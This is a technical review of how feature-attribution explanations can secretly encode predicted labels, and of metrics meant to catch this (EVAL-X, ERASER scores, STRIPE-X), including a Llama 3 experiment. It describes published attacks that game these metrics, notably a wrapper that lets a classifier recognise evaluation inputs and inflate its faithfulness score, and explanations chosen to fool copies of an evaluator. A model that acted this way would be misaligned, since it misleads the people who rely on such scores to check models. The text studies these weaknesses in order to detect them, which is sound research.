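A separately trained evaluator can catch an arbitrary code, such as L2X's use of a single pixel to signal a digit, because it never learned that code. It is much worse at catching an explainer that signals the predicted label with words that already suggest that label. The best-known evaluator of this kind is EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in the same paper that showed L2X was encoding labels.

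### How EVAL-X works

In a delete-and-retrain test, the evaluator trains on inputs that the explainer has masked, so it can learn any code in the masks. EVAL-X trains on random masks instead. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether to keep or blank each feature, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from what is left. Training maximises the average, over examples and coin tosses, of

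log q(y | m(x, r))

This is the accuracy term that L2X and INVASE also use, except that a random mask r replaces the selector's choice s.

*Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X*, a web introduction to the method, gives the example of a selector that shows one pixel on the left for a dog and one on the right for a cat. The evaluator is trained on randomly masked images, in which a left-hand pixel stays visible equally often for dogs and cats, so it doesn't learn to link the pixel's position to a class. If it later receives a highlight with only that pixel, it can use only the pixel's colour to predict the class.

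Jethani and colleagues prove that the best evaluator gives the true probability p(y | x_R) for every set of features R. That probability is how common each label is among all inputs with the same values in those positions, whether or not an explainer would have selected those positions. The proof relies on the mask being independent of the input and the label. The objective is then an average with one term per possible mask, and each term is highest when the evaluator's probabilities match the true ones.

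To test an explainer that comes with its own predictor, researchers compare that predictor's accuracy with EVAL-X's on the same highlights. If the highlights encode the label, the predictor's accuracy should be high and EVAL-X's should be low. The label can be the true label or a trained classifier's output, but all accuracies below use the true label.

A real evaluator only approximates these probabilities. Jethani and colleagues tested how closely EVAL-X does so on their three artificial datasets, where eleven features allow 2,048 different masks. They trained a separate model for each mask and compared these models with EVAL-X using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. EVAL-X scored 0.011 to 0.027 lower on the first dataset and at most 0.005 lower on the others.

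Nobody could repeat this check on digit images, whose 784 pixels allow about 10^236 masks. Choosing pixels by coin toss also leaves about 392 visible, and practically never fewer than 300. EVAL-X is therefore never trained on an image reduced to one pixel, and has to extrapolate when given one.

### Results on digits and chest X-rays

The table shows accuracy with each method's own predictor and then with EVAL-X. A classifier given the full images reached 97.8% on the digits and 78.0% on the X-rays.

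| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

L2X's result on the digits leaves little doubt. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the test set, so an evaluator could score 11.4% by answering "1" every time. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart and the test set had only 300 images, so EVAL-X's results for L2X, INVASE and BASE-X are close to what guessing would give.

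However, a drop in accuracy doesn't measure encoding alone. INVASE highlighted much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could encode little about the label. Its own predictor had trained on that pattern of visible pixels, whereas EVAL-X had trained on random ones. Some of the fall from 93.1% to 50.3% may therefore come from EVAL-X's difficulty with an unfamiliar mask.

The absence of a drop in accuracy is not conclusive either. On the first artificial dataset, L2X left out the control-flow feature in about three-quarters of examples, yet its accuracy was 67.1% with its own predictor and 68.4% with EVAL-X. INVASE's accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 66.8%. Jethani and colleagues could identify the missing feature because they had built the datasets and knew which features should be selected.

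The radiologists ranked REAL-X's X-ray highlights best, which matches the EVAL-X results, but they ranked the other three methods differently. They put BASE-X second, with an average rank of 2.29, ahead of INVASE and L2X. These three were in the opposite order under EVAL-X, although the differences between them were too small to mean much. The radiologists saw the four highlights for each X-ray in random order and could give ties.

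### Training an explainer on the same principle

REAL-X applies the idea behind EVAL-X to the explainer's own training. Like INVASE's selector, its selector is rewarded for accurate predictions and penalized for each feature it selects. But INVASE's predictor learns from the selector's highlights, whereas REAL-X's predictor learns only from coin-toss masks, so it can't learn a code from the selector. REAL-X performs about the same whether the two networks train together or the predictor trains first. On the first artificial dataset, the two versions had EVAL-X AUROC scores of 0.774 and 0.778.

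This training also encourages the selection of control-flow features. If the selector hides the number that determines which formula applies in the artificial datasets, REAL-X's predictor has to compromise between the two formulas. On the first dataset, REAL-X selected 98.4% of the features that mattered, compared with 80.6% for INVASE and 78.5% for L2X.

REAL-X can still produce an encoding explanation when its highlight must be very short. Puli and colleagues ran it on their images of four patches, in which a colour determines whether the upper or the lower animal decides the label, and let it select only one patch. For every image, it selected the animal that decided the label and left the colour hidden. An informed observer could therefore infer the colour from which animal it selected. In a similar test with artificial numbers, at least 80% of its selections followed this pattern.

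REAL-X's digit results show another weakness. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X, although both had been trained in the same way. The selector had probably learned to choose highlights that suited its own predictor's quirks, which EVAL-X did not share. An explainer can also be designed to exploit such quirks.

### Gaming EVAL-X with typical words

Hsia and colleagues set out to get high EVAL-X scores with explanations that use nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. Their first method works as follows:

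1. For each word in the training reviews, compare how often it appears under each label. If "dreadful" is eight times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, its likelihood ratio for "negative" is 8.
2. Run the classifier on a new review to get its predicted label.
3. Highlight the words in that review with the highest ratios for the predicted label.

They tested this on the ERASER film reviews, where the classifier was 92.5% accurate. Anyone with the table of ratios could recover the classifier's prediction from the highlight every time. EVAL-X did not have that table, but it could learn from the training reviews that "dreadful" usually means "negative".

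| Words highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy | Standard deviation over five evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 77.6% | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 83.7% | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 89.4% | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 92.4% | 0.2 points |

Hsia and colleagues count an explainer as detected if accuracy drops by more than 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X detects highlights of one or five words but misses those of ten or more. The drop at ten words is just under the limit, and with a spread of 5.4 points, some of the five evaluators probably detected the method and others did not. A lower limit would help here but would also flag more methods that don't encode the label, since even REAL-X lost seven points on the digits.

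Hsia and colleagues report no EVAL-X scores for random words or for ordinary methods such as LIME. Without those scores, it isn't clear how much of the 92.4% comes from careful selection, because a hundred random words from a film review may already contain a good deal of opinion.

### A code or weak evidence?

It is debatable whether this method encodes the label. Hsia and colleagues define encoding by how the explainer works. If an explainer uses the predicted label and has no other access to the classifier, its explanation encodes the prediction. By this definition, "dreadful" is part of a code even though it is a good reason to expect a negative review.

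The highlight is worthless as an account of the classifier, because a classifier that rated every long review negative would get the same highlight for a long review as one that understood the text. But EVAL-X does not test whether an explanation describes a particular classifier's reasoning. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that Jethani and colleagues were more concerned with justifying the label. If the highlighted words are common in negative reviews and rare in positive ones, an evaluator that answers "negative" is using them as evidence.

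The highlighted words can still mislead, because the explainer uses the whole review to select words that fit its verdict. Puli and colleagues give the example of reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer could predict a negative verdict from "not great", then highlight "terrible" because it is more typical of negative reviews. The evaluator would then get the right answer from a word about the reviewer's day. Puli and colleagues call this prediction-based encoding and count it as true encoding, since the selection of "terrible" depended on words that remained hidden.

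The best place to look for this one-sidedness is the 15 reviews, out of 200 in the test set, that the classifier got wrong. With 100 words, all five evaluators were almost exactly as accurate as the classifier, with hardly any variation. The simplest explanation is that they gave nearly every review the same label as the classifier, including the 15 it got wrong. If so, the explainer found enough typical words to support the wrong label in those reviews too. Accuracy alone can't confirm this. A direct test would give the explainer each label in turn for the same review and record whether the evaluator predicted that label both times.

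Both descriptions are partly right, because each word is weak evidence about the true label and the choice of words conveys the predicted label. EVAL-X was designed to ignore that choice, but the choice still determines which words it receives as evidence.

Whether an evaluator catches the leak also depends on the scoring rule. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, but the proof assumes a perfect evaluator and an average log probability score. Hsia and colleagues claim that their methods score optimally, but they mainly report accuracy, which doesn't penalise overconfidence, so their claim need not contradict the proof. Suppose an evaluator is right on 92.5% of reviews. If it always assigns its prediction a probability of 92.5%, its average log probability is −0.27. If one-sided highlights raise that probability to 99.9% every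 time, its accuracy is the same but its average log probability falls to −0.52.

In Puli and colleagues' image experiment, where log scores closer to zero are better, position-based encoding scored −0.69, the same as guessing. Prediction-based encoding, which showed only the patch most typical of the predicted label, scored −0.41, against −0.34 for the best explanation. The log score penalised it, but only slightly.

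### Consulting copies of the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues' second method uses EVAL-X itself instead of word frequencies. An explainer with access to EVAL-X can try each word of the review and highlight one that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. If every review contains such a word, EVAL-X would be exactly as accurate as the classifier, even with one-word highlights. The highlighted word could be meaningless to a person, since it is chosen only for its effect on EVAL-X.

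Even if a benchmark keeps its evaluator secret, others may be able to train a similar one, because the training recipe is simple and the data are often public. Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators from different random starting points, used their votes to choose which words to show, and tested the highlights on a fifth evaluator that the explainer had not used.

| Words highlighted | Accuracy according to the copies | EVAL-X accuracy |
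|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 92.5% | 83.0% |
| 70 | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 91.0% |

Even one word chosen by the copies transferred fairly well to the new evaluator, EVAL-X, which reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for the single most typical word. But accuracy doesn't improve steadily as explanations get longer, and these results come from one evaluator and 200 reviews. When the explainer used one copy instead of four, accuracy varied by 10 to 13 points between evaluators.

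The transfer can also be read in the metric's favour. Four copies with different quirks are most likely to agree on words with a clear meaning, such as "dreadful", so some of the highlights may contain ordinary evidence that any competent evaluator would recognise. Hsia and colleagues report how well the evaluators performed but don't list the highlighted words, so it is hard to tell how many made sense as evidence.

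### A classifier that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues also attacked sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two ERASER scores that use the original classifier as the evaluator. This time they changed the classifier and kept the explanations the same.

They exploited the fact that a review reduced to a few scattered words, or with some words missing, doesn't look like a normal review. They trained a second network, the case detector, to sort inputs into five cases: a complete review, a highlight from a positive prediction, a highlight from a negative prediction, and what remains of a review after deletion of either kind of highlight. A wrapper around the original classifier then acts on the answer:

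- For a complete review, it passes on the original classifier's output.
- For a highlight, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a review without its highlight, it gives the predicted label a probability of 0.

For the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", the wrapper lowers the probability given the remaining words from 0.4 to 0.0, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7. It also raises the probability given the highlighted words from 0.8 to 1.0, which improves sufficiency from −0.1 to −0.3. The wrapper doesn't change the prediction or the highlight.

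The two scores can be combined by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The probability for the complete review then cancels out:

combined score = m(r) − m(x without r)

where m is the probability of the predicted label, x the review and r the highlight. The maximum is 1, which requires complete confidence in the highlight and none in the rest. The table gives Hsia and colleagues' results for film reviews with the top 10% of words highlighted.

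| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | With wrapper | Combined score, original | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights with the wrapper score higher than every real method without it, but the exact figures for random highlights are doubtful. The same row appears in the results for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't fit the average probabilities that Hsia and colleagues report for film reviews, which imply an original combined score of −0.30. One of the two identical rows is probably a copying error. The original combined scores in the other three rows do fit. With the wrapper, the average probabilities imply combined scores of at least 0.97 in every row, well above those in the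 table. The wrapper's effect is therefore large by either measure, though its exact size is uncertain.

On BoolQ, the wrapper raised LIME's combined score from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00. The classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 58.4 out of 100. The wrapper recognised complete inputs 99% of the time on average, so predictions rarely changed. F1 stayed the same for film reviews and BoolQ, and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other three datasets.

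### Where the wrapper depends on leakage

Unlike a label code, the wrapper can work with an explanation that doesn't encode the label, as the random highlights show. The misleading signal comes from the test's format, because the classifier can detect a test from the damage to the review.

Besides detecting the test, the case detector must work out which label the classifier gave to the complete review, so that it can move the probability in the right direction. It has only a fragment to work from. With random highlights, it has to rely on whatever evidence the fragment contains. With other explainers, it can also use any hint in the selection, because it trains on that explainer's highlights. The case detector is therefore an evaluator that can learn a code, and it sits inside the classifier under test. An explainer that leaks the predicted label would make the wrapper's task easier.

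Consistent with this, the case detector was more accurate with LIME's highlights than with random ones on four of the five datasets, including film reviews (93.7% against 85.0%) and BoolQ (99.8% against 92.2%). LIME explains the predicted class, so its selection of words may be one-sided and reveal the label. The words may also be better evidence than random ones, and these figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

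The wrapper requires control over the classifier, so a benchmark that supplies a fixed classifier and accepts only explanations would block it. The wrapper remains a problem if researchers submit a classifier and an explainer together, or if a company reports the faithfulness of explanations for its own product. In 2020, Slack and colleagues had already used the same weakness to make LIME and SHAP explanations hide a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature. Their classifier behaved differently on the altered inputs that these methods use. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper falsifies the score given to explanations rather than the explanations themselves.

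### Goodhart's law and its limits

Hsia and colleagues see both sets of attacks as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They conclude that neither the ERASER scores nor EVAL-X is suitable as a benchmark. They also reject the objection that such attacks are cheating, since a benchmark exists to make people compete for a higher score. Unlike lower error on ImageNet, which required real progress in computer vision, a near-perfect ERASER score required no improvement in the explanations.

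The argument is strongest for leaderboards, because using EVAL-X to choose between many explainers, or to train one, makes its score unreliable. It applies less when a researcher is checking a method that nobody designed to beat EVAL-X. For example, L2X's selector had adapted to its own predictor but not to EVAL-X, which exposed it easily.

One way to weaken the wrapper is to make the test inputs look natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses altered texts meant to stay within the normal range of inputs to evaluate explanations of language models. Hsia and colleagues accept that their wrapper may fail if it can't distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones. In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed training the original classifier on randomly masked texts. This would make the classifier's own responses to fragments more meaningful, but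 it wouldn't stop a wrapper, which could still detect that words were missing.

Tests of written explanations can also be gamed. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) analyses a test that changes an input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the altered part. The paper proves that a system that always mentions the altered part gets a perfect score on every dataset, even though its explanations don't depend on whether the change affected the prediction.

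In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists sufficiency and comprehensiveness among the standard measures of faithfulness. It also lists a measure that checks whether the feature scores add up to the change in the model's output from a reference input. Some methods pass this check whatever the classifier does, because their formulas guarantee the sum.

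## How can encoding be defined and measured exactly?

Whether a word like "dreadful" is evidence or part of a code depends on how encoding is defined. Puli and colleagues define it with a condition on probabilities, which formalizes the idea that knowing which inputs were selected helps predict the label beyond what their values predict. They also propose a score, STRIPE-X, which estimates this additional information about the label and subtracts a penalty for it.

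### The definition

Let v be the set of features that the explainer selects, a their values and y the label. E_v is 1 if the explainer selects exactly v for a given input, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, in a nonzero share of cases,

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

The right-hand side covers every input in which the features v have the values a, while the left-hand side covers only those for which the explainer selects v.

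Puli and colleagues give the example of telling pneumonia from a cold. An explainer highlights the patient's height if the full record points to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour if it points to a cold. The explainer's choice of height is therefore evidence of pneumonia, even though a height of 170 cm is not.

They prove that an explanation encodes only if the values of the selected features leave some doubt about whether the explainer would select those features, and knowing that it did changes the probability of the label. An explainer that always highlights the same features fails the first condition, so it never encodes. An explainer that chooses between two features according to irrelevant noise meets the first condition but fails the second, so it also doesn't encode.

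The definition covers leakage of the true label if y is the correct class, and leakage of the predicted label if y is the classifier's output.

### Three coins

Puli and colleagues' main example has three fair coins, a, b and c, which each land on 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. If c is 0, the label copies b in the same way. The explainer shows only the coin that the label copies, so it shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

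Suppose it shows that a is 1. Among all tosses in which a is 1, c is also 1 half the time, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half the label depends on b, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. The shown value alone therefore gives label 1 a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

But the explainer shows a only when c is 1. Knowing this rule raises the probability to 0.9, so the explanation is encoding.

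The hidden coin can also make the explanations confusing. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1. The explainer shows "b is 1" if c is 0 and "a is 0" if c is 1. A user who compares the two explanations sees a different coin highlighted with a different value, although neither a nor b has changed. Showing c as well would solve the problem, because c and the copied coin together give the right label a probability of 0.9, even for a user who doesn't know the explainer's rule.

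### Position, prediction and control flow

The coin c is a control-flow feature. Puli and colleagues use "marginal encoding" for explanations that hide such a feature but select other features according to its value. They describe two other kinds of encoding. A five-coin version of the example, with extra coins d and e that don't affect the label, can illustrate both.

In position-based encoding, the explainer might show feature d when the label is probably 1 and feature e when it is probably 0. The value of d leaves the probability of label 1 at 50%, but knowing that the explainer chose d raises it to 90%. The trivial explanation and L2X's single pixels work in much the same way.

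In prediction-based encoding, the explainer first uses all the coins to predict the more likely label, then shows the coin whose value most favours that label. If label 1 is more likely, it shows an a or b coin that landed on 1. The coin's value alone gives label 1 a probability of 70%, but a reader who knows how the coin was chosen can infer a probability of 90%. The word-frequency method that Hsia and colleagues used against EVAL-X is also prediction-based.

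### How other definitions differ

Hsia and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if the predicted label is the only thing the explainer uses from the classifier. The three-coin explainer does not meet this definition because it relies on c instead of a prediction.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an explainer receives only the predicted label "sport" and highlights the word "football", and the classifier labels every article containing "football" as sport. Hsia and colleagues would call this encoding, but Puli and colleagues would not, because the word already determines the predicted label and its selection can add no further information about it. Puli and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to an explainer whose inner workings are unknown, but whether an explanation counts as encoding can then change with the dataset.

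A simpler approach uses only the mask. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) defines class information leakage as mutual information between the class and the mask, above a certain allowance. In the three-coin example this information is zero, because the label is 1 half the time whether the explainer shows a or b. The leak appears only when the mask is combined with the value, so a classifier trained on masks alone, like the one Jacovi and Goldberg used, would miss it. Conversely, a mask that traces the outline of a horse reveals the class, but it isn't encoding if the visible pixels already identify the horse.

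Liu and colleagues analyze commas and other patterns unrelated to the label. Their analysis covers position-based codes but not the three-coin explainer, because its coins are already weak evidence about the label.

The closest match to Puli and colleagues' condition is the nearly identical definition of label leakage in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, by Oosterhuis and colleagues. The paper also rules out feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the value of a hidden feature, even an irrelevant one. If an explainer must show exactly one feature, and every combination of feature values is possible, it can meet this stricter standard only by choosing the feature without regard to the values. In the three-coin example, it would have to show the same coin every time or pick one at random.

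### Scoring the example

EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, predicts the label from the shown values and ignores how the explainer chose them. Its score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, measured in nats, and values closer to zero are better.

For the encoding explainer, the shown coin matches the label 90% of the time. A perfect EVAL-X gives the label a probability of 0.7 when they match and 0.3 when they don't:

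0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

If the explainer always shows c, the evaluator gets no information about the label and scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Given all three coins, the evaluator scores 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33, the best possible result.

An explainer that always shows *a* also has label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but *a* matches the label only 70% of the time, so it scores −0.61. No one-coin explainer that meets Oosterhuis and colleagues' standard can score higher.

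The leaked information is the amount by which the selection reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the value. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the uncertainty (entropy) is 0.611 nats. Half the time the explainer would show this coin, which changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy to 0.325. The other half of the time it would show the other coin, which leaves the label at 50% and the entropy at 0.693. The average is 0.509, so the leak is

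0.611 − 0.509 ≈ 0.10 nats

A reader who knew the rule would score −0.33 instead of −0.44, a gain of about 0.12. The leak is slightly smaller because its calculation also includes tosses where the coin had the same value but the explainer didn't show it.

| Coins shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X score | Leak | EVAL-X minus 3 × leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| c and the copied coin | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
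| Only the copied coin | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −0.75 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues use two standards to judge a benchmark's score. A score weakly detects encoding if an encoding explanation can never achieve the best possible result. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

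ROAR fails both tests. It gives a highlight a higher score the worse a network does when retrained without the highlighted inputs. Removing the three-coin explainer's highlighted coin leaves c and the irrelevant coin, from which the network can't predict the label better than chance. The gap shows which coin was removed, but this adds no information beyond c, which is already in the network's input. This encoding explanation therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, and no non-encoding explanation can rank above it.

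EVAL-X passes the weak test. Its score falls short of the best possible score by the average KL divergence between the label probabilities given the full input and those given only the shown values. The shortfall is zero only if these probabilities match. In that case, the choice of which values to show can't add any information about the label, so the explanation can't be encoding.

The table shows why EVAL-X fails the strong test. The encoding explainer scores −0.44, which is better than always showing a or always showing c and is the highest score any one-coin explainer can get. The weak guarantee therefore offers no protection when a benchmark limits highlight length, because the best non-encoding explanation may be too long.

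If the benchmark measures accuracy instead of log probabilities, even the weak guarantee fails. The evaluator is right 90% of the time with either the copied coin alone or all three coins, so an encoding explanation ties for the highest score.

### STRIPE-X

STRIPE-X subtracts the leak from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × leak

where α is a weight that the researcher chooses. In full, the leak is the average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a), the mutual information between the selection and the label given the shown values. It is zero if and only if the explanation isn't encoding.

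The penalty reverses the ranking in the coin example when −0.44 − 0.10α falls below −0.69. With unrounded figures, this happens at

α = (0.693 − 0.441) / 0.102 ≈ 2.5

A weight of about 1.7 is already enough to put the encoding explainer below the one that always shows a.

STRIPE-X also gives a fixed threshold for detecting encoding. The true EVAL-X score of a non-encoding explanation is never lower than the score of an evaluator that predicts from label frequencies alone. With two equally common labels, that evaluator scores −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 indicates encoding, provided the estimates are good. The threshold changes with the label balance, and would be −0.33 if one of the two labels made up 90% of the data.

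Puli and colleagues prove that any encoding explanation scores below all non-encoding ones if the weight on the leak is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the explanation. Suppose an explainer shows *a* on almost every toss and follows the encoding rule only on a tiny, randomly chosen share of tosses. Its EVAL-X score is close to −0.61 and its leak is close to zero, so it may need an enormous weight to fall below −0.69. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no single weight is sure to catch every encoding explanation.

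Whether a benchmark should require strong detection is also debatable. Always showing c reveals nothing about the label, but a strong detector must rank it above showing the copied coin, which is real evidence. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to rule out hidden information, but not if it is to find the most informative short highlight.

### Estimating the leak

On real data, nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, so Puli and colleagues train two models. EVAL-X estimates the label from the shown values. The second model predicts whether the explainer would make a particular selection, first from the values alone and then from the values and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the selection and the label share information that the values don't provide.

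In the coin example, when a is 1, the explainer shows it 50% of the time. This rises to 64% if the label is also 1 and falls to 17% if the label is 0. The KL divergence measures how far each of these two rates is from 50%. The average of the two divergences, weighted 0.7 for label 1 and 0.3 for label 0, is again 0.10 nats.

The second model needs retraining for every explainer. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this by generating complete inputs consistent with the shown values and running the explainer on them, but it requires a good generative model. With either method, the leak is hard to estimate for a selection that occurs only once or twice in the data. Such selections would be common if the explainer can highlight any ten words in a long review.

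Oosterhuis and colleagues detect leakage without estimating it. In a small artificial problem with ten binary features, they calculated the best predictions that any leak-free selector could achieve for a given average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat this limit, so they must have leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. The calculation requires complete knowledge of the data and works only on small problems.

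Their own method, SUWR, avoids leakage by revealing features one at a time and basing each choice only on what it has already revealed. With the three coins, such a method could reveal c first and then a or b.

### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on the four-patch images from their ROAR and EVAL-X comparisons, in which a colour determines which animal sets the label. They set α to 20, so the estimated leak in the last column is the difference between the EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores divided by 20. Higher scores are better in all three tests.

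| Patches shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.000 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. It also separates prediction-based from marginal encoding, which have the same EVAL-X score. STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X's one-patch highlights, which were the same as the marginal explainer's.

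The estimates look much less reliable than the ranking. If the networks could always tell a cat from a dog, the best explanation would score 0 under EVAL-X, because the colour and the right animal determine the label. The marginal explainer would also score higher, at −0.29, and leak 0.22 nats, almost ten times the estimate. The networks' difficulty recognising animals in patches of 32 by 32 pixels probably explains part of the shortfall, since the best explanation scored only −0.34.

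### The choice of weight

A large weight α makes up for an underestimated leak. With the estimates in the table, the marginal explainer falls below −0.69 only if α is more than about 12. But a large weight also magnifies false leaks. The best explanation has no true leak, but its estimated leak of 0.002 lowers its score by 0.04 points when α is 20. At an α of about 175, it would also fall below −0.69.

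Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20 in every experiment because it ranked known encoding explanations below known non-encoding ones. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a researcher who doesn't know which explanations encode can't choose a weight this way. Reporting the EVAL-X score and the estimated leak separately would remove the need for a weight, and would show whether a low total came from weak evidence or from a large leak.

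Errors in EVAL-X can instead give a perfect score to an explainer that leaks the label. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, two features contain pure noise, but a faulty evaluator always predicts 1 from the first and 0 from the second. An explainer that selects the noise feature according to the label gets a perfect EVAL-X score of 0. The leak would still be 0.69 nats if the second model were accurate, because that model can learn from the real labels that the selection always corresponds to the label. STRIPE-X would then be about −14. If both models were wrong, the leak could go undetected.

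### Llama 3 leaves out a sentence

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews from a template. Each had a first sentence such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow," followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The second sentence is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

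The prompt explained the rule with two worked examples. It told Llama 3 to predict the sentiment about the film, then explain its answer by selecting words from the review, including every word it had looked at. An explanation that followed this instruction would contain the second sentence.

On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 highlighted the adjective that described the film but not the second sentence. In the example above, it highlighted "hollow" when the second sentence was "that is it" and "resplendent" when that sentence was the instruction to reverse. Someone who saw only the highlight would think that the adjective alone determined the label.

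To estimate STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues kept the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, for both estimates. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the leak was 0.114, so with a weight of 20 the total was

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

This is far below the threshold of −0.69, and any weight above about 1.7 would have led to the same verdict. Puli and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's explanations encode even though the prompt was meant to prevent it.

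However, the prompt also included an instruction to select as few words as possible, which conflicts with including everything Llama 3 had looked at. Llama 3 may have omitted the second sentence to be brief. Removing that instruction could test this. The result also comes from one model and one artificial kind of review, so it doesn't show how often current models leave out such a sentence.

### Is an omission the same as a code?

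Llama 3's highlights and L2X's single pixels both meet the definition of encoding, but they mislead in different ways. L2X's pixel contains almost no information about the digit. The adjective Llama 3 highlighted is real evidence, and the reader is missing only the reason it was the relevant one.

In the coin example, an explainer that signals the more likely label by showing d or e has an EVAL-X score of −0.69 and leaks 0.37 nats, which is all the information the coins contain about the label. The explainer that shows only the copied coin scores −0.44 and leaks 0.10 nats.

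An omission is also easier to repair than an arbitrary code, which adding one feature would not turn into a good explanation. When Ellinson and colleagues tested INVASE on artificial data, it selected the control-flow feature in only about 51% of cases and found between 83% and 90% of all the relevant features. Adding the control-flow feature wherever it was missing would have raised the share of relevant features found to more than 99%.

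There is still a good case for treating both as encoding, because in each the explainer uses information that it doesn't show, and an evaluator that learns the patterns in its explanations can recover that information. The omission may even be harder to notice, because the highlighted words look sensible.

But calling both "encoding" can suggest an intention or an arbitrary convention when there is only a tight word limit. Describing Llama 3's highlights as an "omitted control-flow feature" is more informative, and the researcher can see from it what to add.

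## Does withholding explanations at test time solve the problem?

Withholding explanations at test time removes the direct reward for encoding the predicted label, because the evaluator has to predict without seeing the explanation. It doesn't guarantee that a higher score comes from a better explanation. In one experiment with this design, a label code raised the evaluator's accuracy more than four of the seven real explanation methods did.

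Pruthi and colleagues proposed the design in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. They call the classifier being explained the teacher and the evaluator the student. They compare the design to graduate admissions, where applicants can study past applications and the committee's decisions. The reasons for those decisions may help applicants predict future ones, but a stock reason such as "We received far too many applications" won't help, since applicants already know who was rejected.

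### How the protocol works

1. The teacher predicts a label for each of a set of film reviews.
2. One student trains on the reviews and the predicted labels.
3. Another student of the same kind also receives an explanation of each prediction.
4. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new reviews, without explanations.

The score for each student is its simulation accuracy:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

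Here f_T(x) is the teacher's label for review x and f_S(x) is the student's. As in Treviso and Martins' success rate, the term in braces is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so A is the share of new reviews on which student and teacher agree. The value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's.

### Why a label code should add nothing

If the teacher predicts "positive" for a 100-word review, the trivial explanation marks words 1 to 10. A student that has the review and the predicted label could compute this highlight, so it gives the student no new information. The same is true of the punctuation code, or any other code that depends only on the review and its predicted label. A highlight of "dreadful" can give the student new information, because it may depend on how the teacher processes the review, which the student doesn't have access to.

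This argument assumes that the student already has the labels in a usable form. It fails when the labels are anonymous, as in Poché and colleagues' test, where explanations that only named the class helped the student.

The argument is also about information, but a real student learns imperfectly, so an explanation that contains no new information can still improve or worsen its training.

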